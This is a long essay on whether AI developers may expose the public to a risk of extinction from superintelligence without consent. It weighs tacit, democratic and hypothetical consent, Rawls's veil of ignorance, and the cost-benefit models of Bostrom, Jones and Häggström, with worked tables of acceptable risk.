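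Hume thought it absurd to say that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He argued that a poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the artisan to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would have to jump into the ocean to leave. Such a man doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying on board. Hume added that a person can consent tacitly only if he believes that the matter depends on his choice. He called consent "the best and most sacred of any" basis for government, but thought it had hardly ever existed. Even in the English Revolution of 1688, he noted, a majority of some seven hundred people changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million.

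A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, sets out what genuine tacit consent requires. In his example, a chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether there are any objections. Nobody speaks, so everybody has consented. Their silence counts as consent because they know that he is asking for their agreement, how they can object, and when it will be too late. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not do them serious harm. If the chairman asked anyone who objected to signal by "lopping off his arm at the elbow", the board's silence would not be consent.

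Simply living in a country fails this test, because nobody asks residents whether they consent. A state could ask, as the laws of Athens do in Plato's *Crito* when they declare that any citizen who dislikes them may take his property and leave. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought that staying after such an offer would be real consent, even if leaving was unpleasant. Simmons doubts it, because what people value most is often their home, family and friends, which they can't take with them. People who object to the risk from AI are worse off than an Athenian, because moving to another country wouldn't protect them from extinction.

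Some philosophers still defend Locke. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads him as a lawyer might, treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which contrary evidence can overturn. This is more plausible than saying that everyone who travels on a highway has bound himself, whatever he thinks. But a person who publicly objects to the risk from AI has given such evidence.

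### Does using a chatbot count?

A chatbot user's acceptance of the terms of service meets hardly any of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent to the development of superintelligence. The company doesn't ask users at sign-up whether it may build superintelligence, or give them a period for objecting. If a user closes her account, the company can't tell whether she objects to its plans or may just have found a better product, and her leaving doesn't stop those plans. If her job requires the chatbot, refusing to use it could also have serious consequences for her.

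Suppose the company did ask, by announcing that it will begin training on 1 March and inviting objections until 1 February. If a single objection would stop the training, everyone has a veto again. If no number of objections would stop it, Hume's point applies, because people can't consent by keeping quiet about something that doesn't depend on them. The company could promise to stop if more than half of those who replied objected. That would give people some influence, but it would be a vote rather than consent.

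A more promising argument starts from fairness. Simmons distinguishes signs of consent from acts that merely "imply" it. Someone who joins a baseball game may never agree to obey the umpire, but arguably ought to obey him anyway, because she is taking part in a game that depends on its rules. Simmons thinks Locke missed this distinction when he treated using the highway as consent to obey the law. If using the highway creates a duty to obey, that duty comes from fairness or gratitude rather than consent. A defender of AI companies could similarly argue that people who rely on chatbots every day cannot fairly object to the industry that makes them.

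But the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Simmons discusses, meant this kind of fairness for joint enterprises in which people restrict their own freedom under common rules. Those who benefit from other people's restraint owe them the same restraint. A chatbot's users are customers. They pay for a service, or the company chooses to give it to them free, and neither arrangement obliges them to let the company endanger their lives. Using a product also doesn't show support for everything its maker plans, just as people who drive can still oppose a new motorway. Simmons points out that even warm approval is not consent, because consent is an act and approval is an attitude.

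Governments may seem better able to consent through silence, because legislators can learn what frontier developers intend and have the power to stop them. *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus* (Krick, 2017) describes how many committees make decisions this way. The chair says that the group seems to have reached consensus, and if nobody objects openly, the group has decided. Krick warns that such a consensus can conceal anything from full agreement to domination by one party. Members may keep quiet because they feel inferior, want to save face or don't care.

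A legislature that has passed no law is even harder to interpret. A bill may have failed because its supporters ran out of time or couldn't agree on the wording. Without a law, companies may be legally free to build superintelligence, but that doesn't show that the legislature considered the danger and decided the public should bear it.

### What a majority may impose

Hume concluded that because consent is so rare, governments must have some other foundation. One candidate is democratic authorisation, in which a fair political procedure produces a decision that binds even those who voted against it. Unlike consent, it doesn't require their agreement. They can still think the decision is wrong and campaign to reverse it, while accepting that the government may carry it out. The usual justification for binding them is that people who live together need common rules, and giving everyone an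 equal vote is a fair way to settle those rules when people disagree.

This is close to what Greenblatt seems to want when he says that people might "broadly" consent, since broad agreement leaves some people out. It also answers Barnett's historical question. British society didn't consent to the railways, but it makes sense to say that Parliament authorised them. Most adults could not vote for that Parliament, which is a good objection to how it made the decision. Barnett doubts that a few months' study would equip ordinary people to judge questions as complex as AI policy, so the citizens' panel Greenblatt proposed would probably not change his mind. That doubt is about how well the public would decide, not whether a society can decide at all.

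A fair vote still can't authorise everything. Justice Harvard's *Lecture 7*, part of a university course on political philosophy, summarises Locke's view as that the majority may rule but may not violate people's fundamental rights. Locke thought nobody could give a government arbitrary power over his life, because nobody has such power over himself. Simmons is sceptical of arguments that people cannot give up certain rights, because such arguments fit poorly with respect for individual choice. But even if a person could give up her own right not to be killed, it would not follow that her neighbours could give it up for her.

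Yet Locke also allows governments to tax citizens and to require them to sacrifice their lives in war. He writes that a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, but not to hand over a penny of his own money. The power to command exists to preserve the community, and taking the soldier's money, unlike ordering him to march, doesn't serve that purpose. On this view, a majority may sometimes impose a risk of death, but only for the purpose that gave it authority.

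Conscription is the clearest case of a majority imposing such a risk on people who refuse it. Many people think conscription is wrong even when a legislature votes for it, and they have at least as much reason to reject a vote to impose the risk from AI. Those who accept conscription are usually thinking of an attack that the country can't otherwise repel. They also tend to expect the draft to treat rich and poor alike and to make some provision for conscientious objectors.

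A government could argue that it faces an emergency of this kind because a hostile state will otherwise build superintelligence first. This is a serious argument, but the government would have to show that it could not stop the race by agreement. If its own companies are helping drive the race, it is also partly responsible for the emergency. Medical progress and economic growth are weaker grounds. Few people think a majority may draft citizens into a deadly expedition because it would probably make the country richer.

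Even in a real emergency, conscription would differ in important ways from accepting the risk of superintelligence. A conscientious objector may be able to serve as a medic, or may go to prison, but no government can exempt anyone from extinction. Countries generally try to keep children out of their armies, while superintelligence would put children at the same risk as everyone else. After most wars the country still exists, and in a democracy voters can remove the government that started one, which they could not do after extinction or a permanent loss of control. A legislature also drafts people who live under its laws, most of whom can vote for its members. No country claims the right to conscript the rest of the world, but if the US Congress voted to accept the risk from superintelligence, it would be accepting it for people in every other country too.

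## Is it enough that people would agree under fair conditions?

No legislature can speak for everyone whom superintelligence might kill, nor could a company collect all their signatures. A defender of AI development might therefore appeal to the agreement people would give if they could consider the matter properly. Wennberg (2003), in *Modeling Hypothetical Consent*, traces such arguments in political philosophy back to at least the 17th century and also finds them in medical ethics and court opinions.

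Hypothetical consent is most persuasive in medicine. An unconscious patient will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for one, and she can't give it. Yet hardly anyone thinks they should let her die, and the natural explanation is that she would have consented if she had been awake. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2017) adds a case adapted from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and a bystander who doesn't speak his language holds him back. The man objects, but he would have agreed if he had known of the danger.

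A frontier developer could see itself as the bystander, and the people who object to the risk as the man at the bridge.

### Two objections to hypothetical consent

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known reply in 1975, when he criticised the philosopher John Rawls's imaginary social contract. In Enoch's paraphrase, a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a pale form of one. The same seems true of consent, since consenting is a power that has no effect until someone uses it. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking can say that she would have lent it, but not that she did. Enoch compares him to a competitor who asks for a medal because he would have won under other conditions.

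Other critics argue that hypothetical consent does no work. The unconscious patient would have agreed because she wants to go on living and cares about her family and her projects. But these are already good reasons to give her blood, whether or not anyone mentions consent. Enoch sets this out as what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, it runs:

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented to it.
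2. She would have consented because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, since it would be odd if the patient would have consented for no reason. Premise 3 is more open to doubt, because the word "because" is ambiguous. The patient's motives may explain why she would say yes without being good reasons for anyone to treat her. But this objection helps little if we are imagining fully rational people, since they agree for good reasons.

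The argument is awkward for a company that says informed people would accept the risk from AI. If they would accept it because AI might cure cancer, the company could argue that a possible cure justifies the risk, and its critics could answer that argument directly. If well-informed people from many backgrounds tended to accept a risk, that would still be some reason to think it worth taking, but it would not release anyone from a duty to them.

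### Deep commitments and the last word

Enoch accepts the argument up to step 4 but denies that step 5 follows, and he uses an analogy from science to explain why. Suppose a substance affects a cell because it dissolves in water, and it dissolves because of its physical structure. Its solubility still explains something, because substances with quite different structures would have the same effect if they dissolved too. Similarly, the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, a sense of duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctors may treat her whichever of these reasons she would have had, then the fact that she would have agreed is the one that matters.

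To find out when hypothetical consent matters, Enoch imagines two more unconscious patients who would both have refused the transfusion if awake. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects it on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the man who fears needles, but he sees a serious objection to treating the Christian Scientist, even if he isn't sure it should stop them. Her refusal comes from a commitment that is part of who she is, while the man would gladly be rid of his fear. Enoch calls the value at stake nonalienation, which means living by one's own deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can protect it, because what people would agree to can reflect those commitments.

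Consent also protects what Enoch calls sovereignty, a person's right to have the last word on certain matters. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments, but it is his dinner, so she should pass it if he insists, even if he would have decided differently under other conditions. Enoch thinks Dworkin's objection is right where sovereignty is at stake.

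Enoch also thinks sovereignty is central to politics. A dictator whose policies happened to fit everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictator. He therefore calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless".

### Which concern do critics of AI companies have?

Critics of AI companies mostly seem to be complaining about sovereignty. Häggström objects that Sam Altman, unlike the taxi driver, asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters understand it. Even the most accurate prediction of how people would vote could not replace such elections. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises a similar complaint about the patients who might benefit. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human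 AI?* says that, as far as its authors know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families and countrymen for a possible cure.

If the complaint is that people were never asked, hypothetical consent can't answer it. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when a patient is unconscious, but an AI developer could ask most adults. The time and expense of asking them are a weak excuse when companies have planned the project for years. Parents can answer for young children, as they do in hospitals.

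Some people would also have a complaint about nonalienation, even if superintelligence turned out to be safe. Someone may believe that human beings should govern themselves, or that people ought to earn their living, and a world run by machines would be alien to her. Someone else may care most about a cure for his daughter's illness. A doctor can treat the two unconscious patients differently, but a company can't build superintelligence only for the people who would want it. Enoch grants that fitting everyone's deepest commitments would count in favour of a political arrangement. Superintelligence doesn't seem to fit everyone's, so even the part of hypothetical consent that he defends would at most justify the risk to some people.

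### When refusing would be wrong

The philosopher David Estlund defends a different kind of hypothetical consent in *Normative Consent*. Philosophers agree that consent can be void, for example if someone extracted it by threats. Estlund asks why a refusal could not be void too. If it would be wrong for someone to refuse to accept an authority, he suggests, her refusal has no effect and she must obey as if she had consented. This would hold even if nobody had asked her, because refusing would have made no difference.

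In reply to the Transitivity Argument, Estlund accepts that there must be reasons why a person ought to consent, but he argues that her duty to consent could still be an intermediate step in the explanation, itself explained by those reasons.

AI companies might use Estlund's idea to argue that refusing the risk is wrong, because it would leave millions of sick people to die, and that the refusals therefore don't count. But it is hard to see why it would be wrong to refuse a 5% chance that everyone dies, including one's own children. In Estlund's much clearer example of a wrongful refusal, a dog has wandered into a neighbour's garden, and the neighbour refuses to let its owner in just to frustrate him.

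Estlund admits that even then the owner may have to stay out if the dog is safe and will soon come back by itself. Similarly, a person who withdraws consent to sex for a bad reason has still forbidden it. He suggests that people may have a stronger interest in not being imposed upon than in avoiding duties to obey, so a wrongful refusal of a duty to obey could be void while a wrongful refusal to be imposed upon still counts. He says he has not yet explained where this line falls or why. But exposing people to a risk of death clearly imposes on them, so his theory offers the companies little help.

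It may offer more to a government that wants to stop them. Suppose a fair public body ordered a company to halt a training run, and the company replied that it had never accepted that body's authority. On Estlund's view, the company would still have to obey if it would be wrong to refuse that authority.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, values, attitude to risk or generation, so they can't favour themselves.

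Estlund contrasts this with asking what a patient in a coma would want. Her doctors try to find out her actual wishes, whereas Rawls removes people's actual wishes and gives everyone the same desire for "primary goods", weighted as he thinks best. These choosers' decisions therefore don't show what real people want and can't replace asking them, though they may still show whether an arrangement is fair. Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, says that since Dworkin's attack, social contract theorists have concentrated on this kind of justification and avoided explaining how a hypothetical agreement could bind anyone.

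*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies the veil of ignorance to AI. People behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe, and they might also require it to benefit the world's worst-off people. These aims conflict if the technology that could help the worst-off most might also kill them, so people behind the veil need a rule for deciding under risk.

Rawls proposed maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that this would lead to absurd decisions. He thought the choosers should maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who is equally likely to turn out to be anyone would then choose the option that gives people the highest average wellbeing.

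The two rules can give opposite answers about superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to having risky surgery for a fatal condition. Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. They would have about 1,400 years if superintelligence made everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old is today.

Suppose that without superintelligence a tenth of people have 4 years left and the rest have 44, which gives Bostrom's average of 40. Building it carries a 10% chance that everyone dies immediately and a 90% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. For now, every year of life counts as equally valuable.

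| Rule | Without superintelligence | With superintelligence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi: average expected years | 40 | 1,260 | Build |
| Maximin: years in the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | Refuse |
| Maximin applied to prospects: expected years of the worst-off group | 4 | 1,260 | Build |

The choosers would build superintelligence under Harsanyi's rule unless the chance of extinction was above about 97%. If they followed maximin instead, they would refuse even if that chance was one in a billion, because they would judge each option only by its worst outcome, however unlikely.

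### Does maximin really forbid the gamble?

The refusal depends on assuming that everyone has at least four years left. But some people will die today whatever anyone decides. If a chooser might be one of them, her worst outcome under either option is to have no time left, so maximin doesn't favour either. She could break the tie by comparing the next-worst positions. That favours refusing, because extinction leaves nobody alive, while most people survive an ordinary day.

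But a sudden death may not be the worst thing that can happen to someone. Suppose a few people face years of agony that only superintelligence could cure. If their lives are worse than a quick death, refusing to build superintelligence leads to the worst outcome. Choosers following maximin would then have to build it even at a 99% chance of extinction, provided extinction was quick. It is hard to believe that fairness requires this.

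The table's last row shows another way to reverse the refusal. If the choosers compare what each group can expect, the people with 4 years left could gain far more from building than they could lose. They would accept a chance of extinction of up to 99.7%, above the limit under Harsanyi's rule. Bostrom makes the same point about people who are old, sick or poor, and argues that giving them priority would justify building superintelligence sooner. This version of maximin resembles Rawls's difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. But the extra years are only an expectation, and in one case out of ten the worst-off die at once with everyone else.

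Rawls thought maximin made sense only for risky choices in which people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and could suffer an intolerable outcome under the alternatives. Superintelligence arguably meets the first condition, given how much expert estimates differ, and extinction is certainly intolerable. But a person with four years left to live cares very much about gaining more, and anyone behind the veil could turn out to be that person.

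Rawls also designed the veil for choosing a society's basic institutions. He later said that maximin was not meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Building superintelligence is a large-scale decision, and it might change every institution that Rawls cared about. But his principles are standing rules for sharing what a society produces, while building superintelligence is a single gamble, and if it led to extinction there would be nothing left to share.

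A question closer to Rawls's purpose is what standing rule people would choose about who may take such gambles. Someone who might turn out to be a chief executive in San Francisco or a farmer in Malawi would have little reason to let companies decide how much danger the farmer must accept. Harsanyi's choosers would still want to know which decision-maker gets the best results, and they might choose the companies if they trusted the companies' judgement. Behind the veil, they would at least consider the question without knowing whether they own shares in them.

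### Different choosers give different answers

The choosers could use rules other than maximin and expected utility. Chung (2022) explains in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness* that the result depends on whether they know the probabilities, how they feel about risk and which decision rule they follow. He describes work by the philosopher Lara Buchak, who assumes that the choosers are risk-averse but don't look only at the worst outcome. They then reach a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, in which everyone's wellbeing counts but the wellbeing of the worse-off counts more. H. Orri Stefánsson considers choosers who prefer known chances to unknown ones. Such people would presumably be warier of superintelligence than of an equally deadly technology whose dangers engineers had measured. Stefánsson suggests that what people would choose behind the veil depends too much on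 such assumptions to settle the main disputes about fair distribution.

Because Rawls hides people's attitudes to risk from them, the theorist has to supply one, and a small change in it can matter a great deal. In the worked example, if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, at a typical rate of decline that Bostrom takes from health economics, Harsanyi's choosers would still accept up to about a 93% chance of extinction. But if years beyond the 44 that most people already have are worth nothing, building superintelligence at a 10% risk would give an average of 39.6 valuable years, slightly fewer than the 40 people have without it, and the choosers would refuse. Bostrom rejects a similar view, that a life is like a cup which is full at about seventy, because people may think little of extra years only when those years bring illness and loneliness.

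Economic models give much lower limits than 97%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what chance of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. If the planner is quite risk-averse and growth rises to 30%, the limit in one case is about 0.0028%, or one in 36,000, though a less risk-averse planner would accept far more. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. These models count different benefits, so their limits don't measure the same thing. But each limit could be what some reasonable-sounding idealised person would accept.

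Greater caution doesn't always favour avoiding extinction. *Longtermism risk and extinction* discusses an argument that a sufficiently risk-averse person who wants to do good should try to hasten human extinction, because this would rule out the possibility of a long and miserable future. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt extreme risk aversion, but it shows that telling the choosers to "play safe" doesn't settle what they should do.

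They must also decide whose interests count. Bostrom's model uses a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever is decided. On that view, the loss of all later generations does not make extinction worse. Someone who also counts people who could exist only if humanity survives would be far more cautious. Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth, which means that even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of ten billion lives. Such a person might accept a delay of many decades to make superintelligence safer, although many people alive today would die in that time.

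Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for AI their "Faust parameter". He treats it as a matter of individual judgement, and his own is 2%. Better information would not give everyone the same number, because people can still disagree about how much danger is too much and how much humanity's future matters. A developer who says that people would accept a 5% risk under fair conditions is answering both questions for them.

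## Do large expected benefits make consent unnecessary?

A developer could argue that the benefits of superintelligence are large enough to justify the risk without anyone's agreement, real or imagined. This is the cost-benefit approach, which judges an action by its expected gains and losses, added up across everyone. A vaccination campaign that will save 1,000 people but has a 10% chance of killing 50 has an expected gain of 995 lives, because a 10% chance of 50 deaths counts as five deaths. On this approach, the campaign should go ahead, and whether those 50 people agreed matters only if asking them would change the results.

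Governments reason this way about crash barriers and air pollution, and few people object. It is less obvious that the same methods work when everyone could die.

### What is a small risk of death worth?

Economists use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with money. Suppose 10,000 workers would each accept an extra one in 10,000 chance of dying at work this year for $1,000 more in pay. On average, one more of them would die, and together they would receive $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use roughly this figure when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

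In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to the average American, more than the country's annual output per person. He points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next decade, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and people care only about themselves. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national output on reducing the risk every year.

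Jones doesn't claim to know the right assumptions, so he ran the model ten million times with different ones. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of output, according to Gilson (2026), but it was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was negligible or spending did little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. So a company that defends itself with cost-benefit reasoning must also accept that someone should probably be spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to make AI safer.

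But the $10 million figure comes from small risks and can't simply be scaled up to large ones. The worker who takes $1,000 for a one in 10,000 chance of death would not accept certain death for $10 million, because he could never spend the money. As the risk grows, he will ask for more and more per percentage point, until no sum is enough. He also expects his family to survive him and keep the money. Extinction would kill them too, so his wage is weak evidence of how much he would want to be paid to risk it.

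How much people will pay for safety also depends on how much money they have. A farmer in Malawi might be able to spare only a few dollars to avoid a danger that an engineer in San Francisco would pay thousands to avoid. An analyst who adds up these sums gives the farmer's life much less weight than the engineer's. Using the same value for everyone seems fairer, but that is a moral decision, which the analyst can't derive from studies of wages.

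### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Most projects have both winners and losers. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for whether such a project is an improvement overall. A project passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose a new airport is worth $500 million to travellers and costs the residents under the flight path $300 million in lost sleep and lower house prices. The airport passes, because the travellers could pay the residents $300 million and still be $200 million better off.

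The travellers don't have to pay the residents. If they did, and every resident willingly took the money, the residents would have consented to the noise. Without the payment, we can say only that they would have agreed to a deal that nobody offered them. This is hypothetical consent again, and a resident kept awake by the noise can fairly object that she was never compensated.

Defenders of the test reply that governments make thousands of such decisions. Someone who loses from the airport will gain from a bridge or a hospital, and over a lifetime nearly everyone should gain more than they lose. This is a good defence of building airports, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because there would be no later projects to make up for the loss.

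Nobody could pay or receive compensation after extinction, so the winners would have to pay for the risk in advance. The result then depends on which rights the analyst assumes people and developers have. If people have a right not to face the risk, the analyst should ask how much each of them would demand to accept it. Some would refuse any sum, and then no benefit is large enough to pass the test. If developers have a right to go ahead, the analyst should ask how much people would pay to stop them, which can't be more than they have. The two sums may be fairly close for a small loss but are very far apart when lives are at stake.

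### The patient on the operating table

Bostrom counts years of life instead of putting a price on it. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because people who decline to play roulette are not already dying. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades. He instead compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. She might die during the operation, but without it she has only months left, and if it succeeds she can expect many more years in better health.

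His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. As before, people have an average of 40 years left without it, and 1,400 if it works. The second number comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that death rate for life would live for about 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

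(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

Much of this result comes from the 1,400 years, so Bostrom also tries a far smaller benefit. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to 33%. If those 60 years would also be twice as good as life now, each counts double and the limit rises to 67%. Even the 33% limit is more than three times Hubinger's 10%.

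Bostrom has told critics that the model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He notes in the paper that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. His more complicated models account for this reluctance, and they make him more cautious without changing his overall conclusions very much.

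### How long should the patient wait?

In Bostrom's next model, humanity can delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, much as a patient can postpone surgery in the hope of a better surgeon. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the lower risk saves more lives than are lost during that year. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live and that one in 40, or 2.5%, dies during each year of delay.

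Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's delay reduces it to 45%, which is well worth the 2.5%. If the chance starts at 10%, a year's delay reduces it only to 9%, so it is better to launch immediately. Bostrom's formula gives these results for a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
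| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. At speeds in between, the best delay is about nine years, but launching then still carries a risk that most people would find alarming.

Bostrom then changes how much a year of life is worth. If people care 3% less about each later year, the centuries they might gain count for less, so they should wait longer. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, they should launch once it reaches about 15%, rather than 19% without the discount. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should launch at about 25%. If it would be enough better, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner, because impatient people don't want to wait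 for the better life.

The result depends heavily on the assumed death rate of 2.5% a year, which is too high for the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of people alive. Most people with 40 years left will not die soon. If the formula uses 0.8% instead, and the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 6%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% today should therefore wait a few years rather than launch at once. The death rate among people alive now will rise as they age, so this correction matters less for very long delays.

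Nobody can launch a superintelligence yet, and Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on companies being able to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom admits that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for long unless its rivals did too. There is also a risk before deployment, since a system powerful enough to be worth studying might be dangerous inside the laboratory.

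Bostrom acknowledges other limits. The paper considers only people who exist now and treats the launch date as something one person could set, although no one controls it. A badly designed pause could drive development to less careful countries, or require so much surveillance that it led to tyranny. Medicine might also find a way to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years. He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, although it would change his results more than most of the assumptions he varies. He concludes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

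### Trading extinction for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones had earlier weighed the risk of extinction against economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year that people use it. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Since growth adds 10%, using the AI is worthwhile. If the risk were 2% a year, it would be as bad as losing 12%, and people should stop using the AI immediately.

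As people get richer they have more to lose, and extra money adds less to their lives. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra money loses its value. When the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Jones finds that people should then use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one in three chance of extinction. When the coefficient is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which makes them 57% richer if they survive and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

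His second model puts the whole risk at the start and calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a slightly higher risk than fast growth does, because money can improve a life only so much. The model sets no such limit on the benefit of living longer. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter.

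The acceptable risks that Jones and Bostrom calculate, 1.9% and 97%, differ mostly because they expect different benefits from AI. When both assume a moderate gain in lifespan, Jones gets 25 to 30% and Bostrom gets 33%. Greater wealth alone justifies a risk of a few percent at most, unless the value of extra money falls very slowly as people get richer. To justify a risk near 97%, superintelligence would have to let people live for more than a thousand years, and nobody has good evidence about whether it could.

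When Jones gives more weight to future generations, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, because extinction would destroy so much. But if AI also halves the death rate, he finds that even a 90% risk can be worth taking, since every later generation would live longer too. Jones notes that he leaves out the possibility of waiting. If people could make AI safer before using it, later generations would still get their longer lives and would lose very little from a few decades' delay.

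### Häggström's reply to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström raises three objections to Bostrom's paper. The first is that the paper "says not a word about consent", which Häggström thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He considers the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition, and doesn't ask for everyone's consent. Bostrom mentions democratic oversight, but as something a pause might weaken if it moved AI work into the military.

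Häggström also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which were central to much of his earlier work. Bostrom says he has left them for a later paper. Häggström thinks this makes it too easy for Bostrom to disown the conclusion, and that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before the later paper.

Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth. He wanted to work out what follows from one view that philosophers take seriously, as his earlier papers did for the opposite view. He adds that governments care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. Their budgets are consistent with this, but spending little on distant generations is different from not caring whether there are any. A couple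 may save nothing for their great-great-grandchildren and still be horrified by the idea that humanity will end with their children.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom misdescribes what living people want. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom agrees that people's stated wishes may differ from what would serve their own interests, since they may care about grandchildren or future generations, or be mistaken about the facts. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because people who want more time for their grandchildren also want their parents cured soon. That argument doesn't cover people who care about humanity's survival or who don't want to live for 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence for their own good would be paternalism, and Häggström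 rejects paternalism that carries a large chance of killing everyone.

The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person faces the same risk either way. Jones observes that many people don't see the two as equivalent. Suppose a company proposed to kill 800 million people, chosen at random, so that everyone else could live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy would be the same as in a launch with a 10% risk, yet almost everyone would call the proposal mass murder. Bostrom replied to a similar example that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. He may be right, but then we can't tell whether an action is permissible from the numbers alone, and we also have to consider rights and consent.

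### How small risks add up

Expected value can also count against developers. Häggström calculates that a new AI model with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people would cause 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". At $10 million per life, that is a loss of $80 billion. A very successful AI model might be worth more than that, so a cost-benefit analyst could still approve it. A 1% chance of killing everyone would mean 80 million expected deaths and a loss of $800 trillion, or about seven years of world output.

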